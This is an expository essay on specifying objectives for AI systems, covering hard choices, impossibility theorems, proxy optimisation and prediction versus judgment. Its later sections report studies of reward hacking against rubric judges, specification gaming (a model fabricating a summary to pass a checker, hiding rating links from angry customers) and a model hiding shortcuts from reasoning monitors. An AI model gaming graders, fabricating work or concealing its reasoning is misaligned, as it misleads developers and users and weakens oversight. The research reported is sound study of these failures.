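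One option may also be better even though the patient can't tell. Chang answers that people have a special authority over how things feel to them, so someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea isn't missing any information about which tastes better. This is persuasive for drinks, but less so for a year of headaches that the patient hasn't had yet, and even less for a choice between two careers, where nearly everything relevant lies in the future. Chang replies that people can be confident enough in such judgments to act on them, and that it would be odd if all these judgments were mistaken in the same way.

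The patient's choice may not reveal how they rank the options, though economists who equate preferences with choices would say it does. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the economists' inference. If Alice takes apple pie over lemon sorbet, she may think the pie is better, or she may think the two are on a par and have simply picked one. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, adds that she may have started with no preference and formed one by thinking about it. The choice looks the same in all three cases, so a machine can't tell them apart from a record of choices.

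The economists' reply has some support. Suppose the patient can trade one option for another. The patient starts with the shortened week of pain and trades it for the year of headaches, since neither is better. Neither the year nor the original week is better, so the patient trades again and ends up with an extra hour of pain and nothing in return. A person who assigned a number to each option would never do this. But the patient could also avoid the loss without numbers, by remembering the shortened week and refusing to end up with anything worse. The example therefore shows that someone without a complete ranking has to be careful, but not that everyone has one.

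If two treatments are on a par, neither is worse, so it seems to me that a single patient has no complaint if made-up numbers favour one of them. This is less clear for 10,000 patients. If the hospital's formula scores surgery at 70.1 and drugs at 70.0, every one of them has surgery, and a trivial change in the price of a drug could switch all 10,000 to drugs. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, Chang objects that forcing a ranking on such options distorts the values involved, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. Her remedy is to have machines recognise hard choices and hand them to people. Oxford's Faculty of Law, in *The Parity Model*, describes a project in which Chang is developing this idea with public funding for AI safety research.

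### Several objectives in one sum

Engineers usually deal with conflicting objectives by giving each a weight and adding them up. Wang describes how the planning software in a driverless car does this. At every moment, it scores possible paths on safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, where lower scores are better, and takes the path with the lowest weighted total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios until the car drives well. According to Wang, nobody claims that the results reflect a defensible moral view about how to share risk between road users.

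A weighted sum reduces every option to one number, so it always produces a complete ranking. That makes it useful, but Wang thinks it is also why a weighted sum can't represent a hard choice. If two options were on a par, meaning that neither was better but they weren't equal either, the sum would still rank one higher or score them as equal.

One alternative is to postpone deciding how much each goal matters. When a liver becomes available for transplant, sending it further can reach a sicker patient, but the journey takes time and puts the organ at risk. Wang discusses a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical data from the United States. They recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances and how sick the recipients were, instead of combining these into one score. They then discarded any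 policy if another did better on one measure and no worse on the rest. The remaining policies form what economists call a *Pareto frontier*, where any gain on one measure means a loss on another. The researchers left the choice among these policies to policymakers.

Keeping only the options on the frontier removes the clearly bad ones, but it doesn't identify the hard choices. Wang points out that two options can both be on the frontier even when choosing between them is easy. For example, a policy that saves a thousand lives and one that saves a single life but is a few dollars cheaper could both be on it. The frontier also doesn't show whether two options are on a par or exactly equal.

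Wang therefore suggests giving a machine several sets of weights, each of which would be a reasonable way to balance the objectives, and letting it act only when they all agree. Suppose two painkillers have scores out of ten for relief and for keeping the patient alert. The first scores 8 and 4, and the second scores 4 and 8. One set of weights counts relief at 0.6 and alertness at 0.4, and the other set reverses them:

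| | Relief 0.6, alertness 0.4 | Relief 0.4, alertness 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First drug (8, 4) | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Second drug (4, 8) | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| First drug, slightly improved (8.5, 4) | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| First drug, greatly improved (9, 6) | 7.8 | 7.2 |

The two sets rank the original drugs differently, so the machine would report a hard choice. A slight improvement to the first drug leaves the rankings different, as Chang's argument requires, but a large improvement puts that drug first in both.

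This neatly represents parity with ordinary arithmetic, but Wang offers it as a concept and didn't test it on a working system. The owners must still be precise, now about which weights are reasonable. If 0.4 is acceptable and 0.39 isn't, a small change in a drug can still turn a hard choice into an easy one. The machine also needs a way to proceed when the sets of weights favor different options. A hospital can ask the patient, but Wang concedes that a car in traffic can't ask its passenger about every hard choice.

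### Four conditions that can't all hold

So far the payoffs have belonged to one person or one organisation. Adding more people brings difficulties that remain even if everyone's welfare fits on a single scale. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, looks at decisions that affect who will exist in the future and how well they will live. A system that divides a health budget between fertility treatment and care for the elderly would make such decisions, whether or not its designers thought of them that way. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain conditions that most people find attractive. Eckersley considers the following four, which come from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, to be the simplest set:

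- **Quality.** There is some population of equally and very well-off people that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone who exists better off, and adding more people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take any group of well-off people and choose two lower levels of welfare. If enough people live at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone, including the well-off group, to live at the middle level.
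- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, each is perfectly equal, and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.

An example with made-up numbers shows how these conditions conflict. A welfare of 100 means an excellent life, and anything from 1 to 3 means a life barely worth living.

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 100 |
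| Q | the same 1,000 people at 101, and a very large number of others at 1 |
| R | as many people as in Q, all at 2 |
| S | as many people as in Q, all at 3 |

Let P be the excellent population that the quality condition guarantees. From P to Q, everyone gains a little and many people with lives worth living join them, so Q is at least as good as P by dominance addition. From Q to R, the 1,000 fall from 101 to 2 and the huge crowd rises from 1 to 2, so R is at least as good as Q by inequality aversion, provided the crowd is large enough. S is better than R by egalitarian dominance, because everyone has 3 instead of 2. S is therefore better than P. But everyone in S has a life barely worth living, so the quality condition implies that P is at least as good as S, which is a contradiction.

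An objective function is a complete ranking, so any function that covers these populations must break at least one of the four conditions. People can still write such a function. For example, one that adds up everyone's welfare ranks S above P, which breaks the quality condition. Some philosophers accept that result. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such function into powerful systems while people disagree so much about which condition to give up.

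Having a machine learn the function from people's choices doesn't solve the problem either. Eckersley argues that people hold all four intuitions, so their answers to a series of comparisons would conflict in the same way, and a system that turned those answers into one complete ranking would still have to override some of them.

Eckersley would instead let the objective be uncertain. One version is a *partial ordering*, which can rank two outcomes, treat them as equal or leave the comparison open. At least two comparisons in the circle must stay open. If only the one between S and P were open, the machine would still rank S above R, R at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as P, and those rankings together put S above P.

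In the other version, the machine has a probability for each comparison, such as a 70% chance that Q is better than P. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the chances of breaking each condition must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. Eckersley proves more generally that when $n + 1$ comparisons form a circle, at least one condition has a chance of $1/(n+1)$ or more of being broken. A machine could take the action most likely to be best if that action's probability exceeded the next one's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

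Both versions represent the conflict, but they are incomplete in the cases where people most want an answer. A partial ordering provides no payoffs for the comparisons it leaves open. A 70% chance that one outcome is better doesn't specify how much better it would be, and the expected-payoff rule needs that information whenever the machine is unsure of the state. Eckersley lists options for when the machine can't decide, including doing nothing, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, but admits that none is ideal.

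The theorem also covers less than its title might suggest, because it concerns populations of different sizes. A bank screening payments or a doctor choosing a painkiller doesn't affect who is born. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among other values, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites impossibility results about fairness in prediction, but each conflict needs its own proof.

### Whose payoffs count

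Someone has to decide whose payoffs count before anyone can state them. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals even at other people's expense, from *social alignment*, in which it pursues the goals of society as a whole, including everyone it affects.

Their example is Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for longer. The system also makes its users more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed to learn this, he gave the machine too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he carries on anyway, the machine is doing what he wants and the failure is social. The software and its effects could be identical in both cases. In the first, Mark could improve the objective by thinking harder about what he cares about. In the second, as with the factory's smoke,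 the remedy has to come from laws, social norms or market pressure.

Economists call an effect like this polarisation an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on people who didn't agree to it. Social alignment would include externalities in the payoffs, weighing harms as society would. Some harm could remain, since Korinek and Balwit allow that a system might be worth having even if it displaces some jobs.

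Anyone who uses a single function to state payoffs for every situation has to choose how to combine people's welfare, and the standard methods can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy gives two people welfare of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. A utilitarian function adds the figures, so the first policy scores higher, by 10 to 8. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off person, so the second policy scores higher, by 4 to 1.

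Voting doesn't reliably settle such matters either. If one person ranks three policies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet noticed this cycle, and in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining individual rankings has some comparable defect unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit conclude that a complete set of social preferences is generally out of reach. Eckersley is less worried by Arrow's theorem because the theorem assumes that nobody can compare one person's gain with another's loss, and an AI system might not face that restriction. Even when such comparisons are possible, some questions remain unsettled, as the two policies above show.

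Korinek and Balwit define a system as socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings that society generally accepts, such as the view that it is good to save lives. This is more modest than requiring a full ranking, because people who can't agree on one may still agree that A is better than both B and C. Human rights similarly rule some things out and leave people free to disagree about the rest. The agreed part of the ranking is larger if near-universal agreement is enough. It shrinks as the group grows, so a company will find it easier to agree on a machine's goals than a country will.

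In some of the remaining cases, society may be content to let operators decide for themselves, as it does with the design of most products. In others, it needs an institution to decide. Public bodies already set some very difficult payoffs. Eckersley notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency puts a monetary value on reducing the risk of death, and that Britain's National Health Service assigns a value to each year of life, adjusted for its quality. An agency's software can use such figures to compare options that citizens might never agree how to rank, as long as people accept the agency's right to choose the figures.

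## What happens when a machine optimises an incomplete objective

Even an agency with agreed figures for life and health will leave something out of its software's objective, because nobody can think of everything that citizens value. An objective that covers nearly everything sometimes works nearly as well as a complete one. But a machine can also use up whatever the objective omits, and the harm then depends on how bad it is to run out of it.

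### Ten hours of effort

Suppose a firm has ten hours of staff time a day for customer service, and software splits them between answering new queries ($a$ hours) and following up old ones ($b$ hours). The firm cares about both, and each extra hour on either task helps less than the one before:

$$U = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}, \qquad a + b = 10$$

New queries are easy to count, so the firm scores the software on $a$ alone. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal. The software starts with two hours on new queries and shifts more time to them to raise its score.

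| Hours on new queries (the score) | Hours on follow-ups | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving the first hour from follow-ups to new queries is worthwhile because it adds 0.32 to the value of new queries and takes only 0.18 from follow-ups. Moving the last hour adds 0.16 and takes away 1. The score rises with every hour moved, so a manager who watches only the score sees steady improvement. A manager who also checks the true value at five hours sees no problem with the proxy. The firm ends up worse off than it started only after new queries take more than eight hours.

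### Leaving out one attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that, under certain assumptions, any incomplete objective eventually does this kind of harm. Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person values, and the person's true utility $U$ rises with each of them. A resource limit, $C(s) \le 0$, makes the attributes compete, because raising any one of them uses up more of the limit. Each attribute also has a floor $m_i$ below which it can't fall. The person gives the machine a proxy utility function $\tilde{U}$ that covers only a set $\mathcal{J}$ of the attributes, and the machine raises it as far as it can:

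$$\max_{s} \; \tilde{U}(s_{\mathcal{J}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(s) \le 0, \;\; s_i \ge m_i$$

According to the first theorem, if the machine settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above that value, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

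A floor may be tolerable, but the second theorem shows when the result is disastrous. For any level of true utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy will bring true utility down to that level or below if a missing attribute's floor is low enough. This holds for every continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it covers, whatever route the machine takes. The theorem also requires the set of feasible states above any given utility to be *compact*, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, like those in the ten-hour example, are a typical reason for this.

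The number of goods an objective omits is a poor guide to the damage, which depends heavily on how far the value of an omitted good can fall. Suppose a machine divides 100 units among ten goods, each worth the square root of its amount. The best division is ten units each, for a total value of 31.6. If the objective omits one good, the machine gives it nothing and gives 11.1 units to each of the other nine. The total is then 30.0, a loss of only 5%. Now suppose each good is worth the logarithm of its amount, which is closer to how people value food or air. As the tenth good runs out, its value falls without limit, and so does the total, however well the machine manages the other nine.

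Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens with any other pair.

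The best possible total in this example is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the proxy adds up only revenue and engagement quality, the machine ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. The loss is serious but limited. Pushing well-being below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it, because negative numbers have positive squares. The example therefore shows the rise and fall but not the theorem's worst case.

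### When an omission does little harm

The theorem assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources, but many don't. Software that plans delivery routes to save fuel will usually also reduce exhaust fumes, even if the objective omits them. There are also some other omitted goods that the machine can't affect.

The shape of the true values also matters. If an hour on new queries were always worth three times as much as an hour on follow-ups, the firm would want all ten hours on new queries, and the proxy would lead to the right answer. The compactness condition rules out such cases.

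The machine may also stop early. In the ten-hour example, the firm gains from any stopping point between two hours and eight. A weak optimiser might never get past six, so its owners could use the proxy for years without trouble. If they then switched to a stronger optimiser, the proxy could start doing harm even though nobody had changed it. A good record with an older system is therefore weak evidence that an objective is safe.

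Owners can sometimes raise the minimum for an omitted attribute themselves. If the firm required at least three hours of follow-ups, the software would stop at seven hours on new queries, where the true value is 4.38, below the best possible value but above the starting one. This works only for attributes that somebody has thought of, but a minimum is much easier to write than a full payoff for follow-ups.

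### Holding things still and changing the score

One remedy in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is to make the machine keep every attribute the proxy leaves out unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy gives the right payoffs when everything else stays the same. In the ten-hour example, the software could do nothing, because every hour it adds to new queries comes out of follow-ups. It would be useful only if some staff were idle. The machine also has to know which attributes to leave alone, and the owners couldn't list them all in the first place. Some researchers have tried to limit a machine's overall effect on the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

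The second remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each check, the owners score the machine on the attributes where resources would do the most good. The firm would begin by scoring new queries and stop the software at five hours, when an hour is worth the same on either task. If the software had already reached six hours when the firm checked, the firm would score it on follow-ups for a while.

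This requires less of the owners than specifying a complete objective, because they only need to compare attributes as things currently stand. But it works only if the machine acts slowly relative to the checks and doesn't interfere with them. The machine must also be *efficient*, meaning that whatever it takes from an unmentioned attribute goes into the mentioned ones. Otherwise, it might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

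The owners must also be able to tell when an attribute left out of the objective is getting worse. A firm can count its follow-up calls, but a social network that can't measure community well-being won't know when to change the score. In practice, this difficulty of measurement seems a bigger obstacle than how often the owners check.

Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. Suppose a firm spends 1, 4 and 7 hours on three tasks, each worth the square root of its hours, for a total of 5.65. It tells the software to shift hours between the first and third tasks and leave the second alone. The software settles on 4 hours for each task, for a total of 6, the most that twelve hours can produce. With more tasks, the firm would repeat the step, each time pairing the task where an extra hour adds the most value with the one where it adds the least. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this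 leads to the best possible state, provided that the machine meets the requirements of both remedies and returns never increase.

### Grades and reputation

In Prat's admissions example, grades stand in for the university's long-run reputation. Places are scarce, as staff hours are, so software that admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades may turn away people who would have done more for that reputation. Nobody can calculate the point at which selecting for grades starts to do harm, because nobody knows how grades and reputation are related. The predictions also rest on a partial sample, since the university has grades only for the applicants it admitted who then enrolled.

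Grades have the advantage that anyone can check them. Prat draws on a model by the economists Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole, in which an organisation sets a mission for its leaders. A simple mission, such as admitting students who will get high grades, motivates leaders strongly because their success is easy to measure. A "fuzzy" mission, such as furthering the university's reputation, is closer to the real goal but motivates them less. Prat suggests that cheaper prediction strengthens the case for rewarding leaders' judgment. Software doesn't need motivating, so this argument for simple missions applies to admissions officers but not to their programs. But the programs still need a number to maximise, and a university may wait decades to learn how an intake of students affected its reputation.

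A proxy can also get worse once people know about it. Prat points out that developers usually assume future cases will come from the same source as past ones, whereas applicants and fraudsters respond to the rule. A consulting industry already studies admissions criteria and advises applicants on how to meet them. For example, running a school club might be a good sign when only keen pupils do it. If the software rewards it, every ambitious pupil will start a club, and running one will no longer show which pupils are keen.

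Fraudsters adapt in the same way, by changing the details they give the bank, though this mainly makes the bank's predictions less accurate rather than changing its payoffs. The university's rule, however, also affects how pupils spend their school years, which the university may care about too. Past data can't show how people will react to a rule that nobody has used yet. Prat therefore recommends modelling people's behaviour, including their response to the rule, but this makes judgment even harder.

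### Rubrics for medical answers

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can train a model on a proxy and measure the real goal separately. Rewards are imperfect even in mathematics and programming. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that they typically ignore the intermediate steps of a solution or depend on a limited set of tests. Medical advice often has no answer key, so developers may write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

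Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model this way on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They used a weaker judge for some runs and a stronger one for others. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the criteria that the trained model had newly earned credit for. With the weaker judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part.

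A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes in applying the rubric, but it can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred its answers from after training, while models that graded without one preferred its answers from before. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

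This looks much like a case of the omitted-attributes theorem. Most of the gains were on criteria that reward an answer for including something, and the easiest way to include more is to write a longer answer with more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlational evidence for that explanation, and a rubric with better criteria for accuracy and brevity might have done less damage.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the rise and fall during training by testing a model every 20 steps on medical questions from outside its training set. The training judge and a stronger judge both marked the answers. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its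 peak. The stronger judge makes mistakes too. If it were always too harsh by the same amount, that would lower all its scores but wouldn't explain the decline. However, its mistakes could have changed as the model changed.

Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick works every time. This makes a rubric harder to exploit but doesn't add any missing criteria. With about half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's average score late in training was about 2 points higher in medicine and 7 in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

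### Gaming a score at work

Models also exploit gaps in their instructions after training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define *specification gaming* as an action that scores highly but that the developers or users didn't intend. They built eight settings where models could do this. In one, a customer-service model has to send every customer a link to rate the conversation, but can protect its score by not sending it to angry customers. In another, a sales model can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales.

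In a third setting, the model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The checking program tests only whether every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

Every leading model in the study gamed its score at least some of the time in most of the settings. Newer models have come out since the study tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so its results for open models may be more lasting. It compared four pairs of these models, before and after they were trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others.

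Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular tricks in training or a more general way of thinking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives a reason to suspect the latter. Working out what the grader will reward is a reliable way to do well under almost any scoring rule, so a model may learn to do this whatever the task.

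Telling the models not to use a specific exploit reduced gaming almost to zero in the sales setting, but by much less in the coding settings. The researchers knew which exploit to forbid because they had built the settings themselves. As they point out, developers seldom know all the exploits in advance, which is the same difficulty that left the objective incomplete.

### A penalty on written reasoning

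Developers can also penalise shortcuts during training, but a penalty affects only the shortcuts it detects. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out Google's approach to safety for a model released that October. One of the company's examples is a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning, which it produces before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

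Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61% over the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't scored, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned by the model, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% fall would then come from the model using fewer telltale words even for shortcuts it still mentioned.

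The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so other runs may give quite different numbers. But it is easy to see what the objective left out. Google wanted fewer shortcuts and reasoning that people could read to find out what the model was doing, yet the penalty applied when the model mentioned a shortcut and not when it hid one. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

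## Working out payoffs after the prediction arrives

Google's penalty, the university's admissions rule and the medical rubrics were set before anyone knew which cases would come up. People can instead leave some payoffs open, let the machine predict the state, and then work out the payoffs for that state alone. This *case-by-case judgment* takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it improves enough decisions to make up for the delay. Agrawal and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this trade-off in their 2019 chapter.

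### A caterer with two menus

The model has two states, with probabilities $\mu$ and $1-\mu$, and the decision-maker has two actions. The safe action pays $S$ in both states. In each state, the risky action pays either a high amount $R$ or a low amount $r$, where $R > S > r$, but the decision-maker doesn't yet know which. Before any thought, the chance that the risky action pays $R$ is $v$ in each state.

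Suppose a caterer's usual menu earns 6 with any guests. A new menu would earn 10 if it brought in new business and 0 if it didn't. The guests will be either a wedding party, with a probability of 0.6, or a conference. The caterer hasn't worked out what the new menu would earn with either group, and gives it an even chance of earning 10 with each. Software can predict which group is coming, but the caterer has to work out what the new menu would earn with them.

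In each period of thought, the caterer has a chance $\lambda$ of reaching the answer, and each period of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by a discount factor $\delta$, which is below 1. On average, waiting for the answer multiplies the payoff by

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)\delta}$$

This number measures how effective judgment is after allowing for delay. If $\lambda$ is 1/2 and $\delta$ is 8/9, it is 0.9. The caterer's expected payoffs are then:

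| | No prediction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **No judgment** | 6 | 6 |
| **Judgment** | 6.3 | 7.2 |

With neither prediction nor judgment, the caterer serves the usual menu, because the new one earns only 5 on average. A prediction alone doesn't change this choice, because even if the caterer knows a wedding party is coming, the new menu is still equally likely to earn 10 or 0.

With judgment alone, the caterer should think about the wedding party, since it is the likelier group. Half the time, the caterer learns that the new menu would earn 10 with them. Serving it then has an expected payoff of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$, because the caterer still doesn't know what it would earn with a conference. The other half of the time, the caterer stays with the usual menu and earns 6. The average payoff is 7, which the delay reduces to 6.3.

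Thinking about the conference as well isn't worthwhile. After good news about the wedding party, thinking about the conference is equally likely to bring good or bad news. If the news is good, the new menu earns 10 for certain. If it is bad, the new menu earns 6 on average, no better than the usual one. The average is still 8, so the extra thought only adds delay, which lowers the total to 5.94. After bad news about the wedding party, the new menu could earn at most 4 on average, so the caterer should stop thinking and serve the usual one.

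With both, the caterer thinks only about the group that is coming. Half the time the new menu earns 10, and otherwise the usual one earns 6, for an average of 8, or 7.2 after accounting for the delay. The prediction keeps the caterer from thinking about guests who never arrive, and from serving the new menu to a group the caterer hasn't considered.

### When better judgment makes a prediction less valuable

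Economists call two things *complements* if more of one makes the other more valuable, and *substitutes* if it makes the other less valuable. For this caterer, prediction and judgment are complements. The prediction adds 0.4 to the expected payoff when the effectiveness of judgment is 0.8, 0.9 when it is 0.9, and 1 when judgment is instant. When effectiveness is 0.75 or below, thinking takes too long to be worthwhile even with a prediction.

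Now suppose the two groups are equally likely. A new menu that succeeds with only one of them earns 5 on average, less than the usual menu's 6, so thinking about the second group can save the caterer from a mistake. Once effectiveness passes 0.9375, a caterer without a prediction should think about the second group whenever the news about the first is good. Above this threshold, faster thinking helps this caterer more than one with a prediction, because it speeds up two rounds of thought instead of one. The value of the prediction falls from 1.17 at the threshold to 1 when judgment is instant, so prediction and judgment are substitutes in this range.

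Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. Their proof also requires that judgment not be too easy. In the example, though, the value of a prediction drops only slightly when judgment becomes very easy, and someone who could judge instantly would still pay for the prediction.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal and colleagues describe another way prediction and judgment can stop being complements. Someone with a better tool may put in less effort. In one version of their model, people cut back until they succeed exactly as often as before, so the tool saves them time without improving their results. People who judge payoffs well then gain no more from the tool than people who judge them badly.

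### Which cases people should judge

A real caterer serves many kinds of guests. Some kinds come so often that the caterer has already worked out the payoffs, so software can choose the menu. For less common kinds that the software can still recognise, the caterer works out the payoffs when they turn up. When the software can't tell who is coming, the caterer serves the usual menu. In the model, these three cases are worth 8, 7.2 and 6. If they make up 70%, 20% and 10% of events, the average is 7.64.

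Better prediction gives people more to judge when it lets the software recognise guests it used to confuse. If that happened for 5% of events, the average would rise by 0.06 and the caterer would have more to judge. Writing down the payoffs for another 5% of events that the caterer now judges would raise the average by 0.04 and leave the caterer less to judge. Whether better AI leaves people with more or fewer decisions therefore depends on which of these improvements happens faster.

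Agrawal and colleagues conclude, surprisingly, that a machine can do as well as a person in the most complex cases. If nobody can predict the state well enough to improve on a default action, the machine can carry out the default. This holds in their model because the safe action has the same payoff in every state. The conclusion is less reassuring when the default can do harm, as it did for the hospital waiting for oxygen.

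Whether anyone exercises judgment can also depend on who pays for it. Agrawal and colleagues consider a buyer who hires a contractor to make the decisions. A contractor on a fixed price bears the whole cost of judgment and gains nothing from it, so doesn't exercise any. If the buyer agrees to cover the contractor's costs, the contractor can exercise judgment. They therefore expect contracts that cover costs to become more attractive as machines recognise more situations that people still have to judge.

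### Hidden opportunities and hidden costs

People often start with a rough estimate of a payoff and then notice something that changes it. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) model judgment as the ability to notice such things, and treat good and bad surprises separately.

Suppose an organiser must choose between a hall and a park for a concert. The hall earns 6. The park earns 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet day, and the two are equally likely. There is a 20% chance of a hidden opportunity that would add 5 to the earnings on a dry day, such as a broadcaster who would pay to film an open-air show. There is also a 20% chance of a hidden cost that would subtract 5, such as regular concert-goers who can't walk across a field and would want refunds. The opportunity and the cost never occur together.

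Without a forecast, the organiser plans to use the hall, since the park earns less on average, at 5. Finding a hidden cost at the park makes no difference, because the organiser wasn't going to use it. Finding the broadcaster raises the park's average to 7.5, so the organiser switches and gains 1.5. The organiser finds the broadcaster 20% of the time, so the ability to find opportunities is worth 0.3.

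With a perfect forecast, the organiser uses the park on dry days and the hall on wet ones. Finding the broadcaster no longer changes the decision, but finding the hidden cost does, because the park would earn only 5 on a dry day and the hall earns 6. Switching to the hall gains 1 on a fifth of the dry days, so the ability to find costs is worth 0.1.

If the forecast arrives with probability $e$, finding opportunities is worth $0.3(1-e)$ and finding costs is worth $0.1e$:

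| Chance of a forecast | Value of finding opportunities | Value of finding costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Better prediction is therefore a substitute for one skill and a complement to the other. For someone equally good at both, the total value falls from 0.3 to 0.1. In general, the total rises only if $S - r > 2(R - S)$, that is, if the possible loss from the risky action is more than twice the possible gain. If the hall earned 7, for example, the total would rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

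Agrawal and colleagues conclude that cheaper prediction will shift demand towards people who can spot hidden costs. This assumes that people choose the safe option when they have no prediction. Suppose the park earned 4 on a wet day. It would then average 7, and the organiser would choose it without a forecast. Only hidden costs could change that decision, and a perfect forecast would reduce the value of finding them from 0.3 to 0.1. The conclusion is more convincing for a hospital that operates on patients only when it has good evidence than for a company that habitually takes risks.

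Under certain conditions in the same paper, better judgment about hidden costs favours a machine that predicts more often over one that predicts more reliably, because the judge can catch some of the mistakes. In the 2019 chapter, better judgment instead makes accuracy more valuable than frequency. Neither result is safe advice for someone choosing a machine without knowing which model fits the case.

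### Leaving decisions to the machine

A person who could improve every decision may still do best to ignore some of them. Suppose a manager is responsible for four kinds of decision. A machine predicts the state in all of them, so the manager helps only by catching hidden costs. Catching every hidden cost would be worth 0.6 in the first kind of decision, 0.4 in the second, 0.2 in the third and 0.1 in the fourth. The more kinds the manager watches, the smaller the share of costs he or she catches:

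| Kinds watched | Share of hidden costs caught | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| The top one | 90% | 0.54 |
| The top two | 80% | 0.80 |
| The top three | 60% | 0.72 |
| All four | 50% | 0.65 |

The manager should watch only two of the four kinds. Watching a third would gain 0.12 on that kind but lose 0.20 on the first two, because the manager would miss more mistakes there. The machine therefore decides the other two kinds alone, even though the manager would catch some of its mistakes by watching them.

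Agrawal and colleagues describe this using the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over what happens. The manager has formal authority over all four kinds of decision, but the machine has real authority over two. So if an organisation says that a person is responsible for every decision, that is weak evidence that anyone examines each one.

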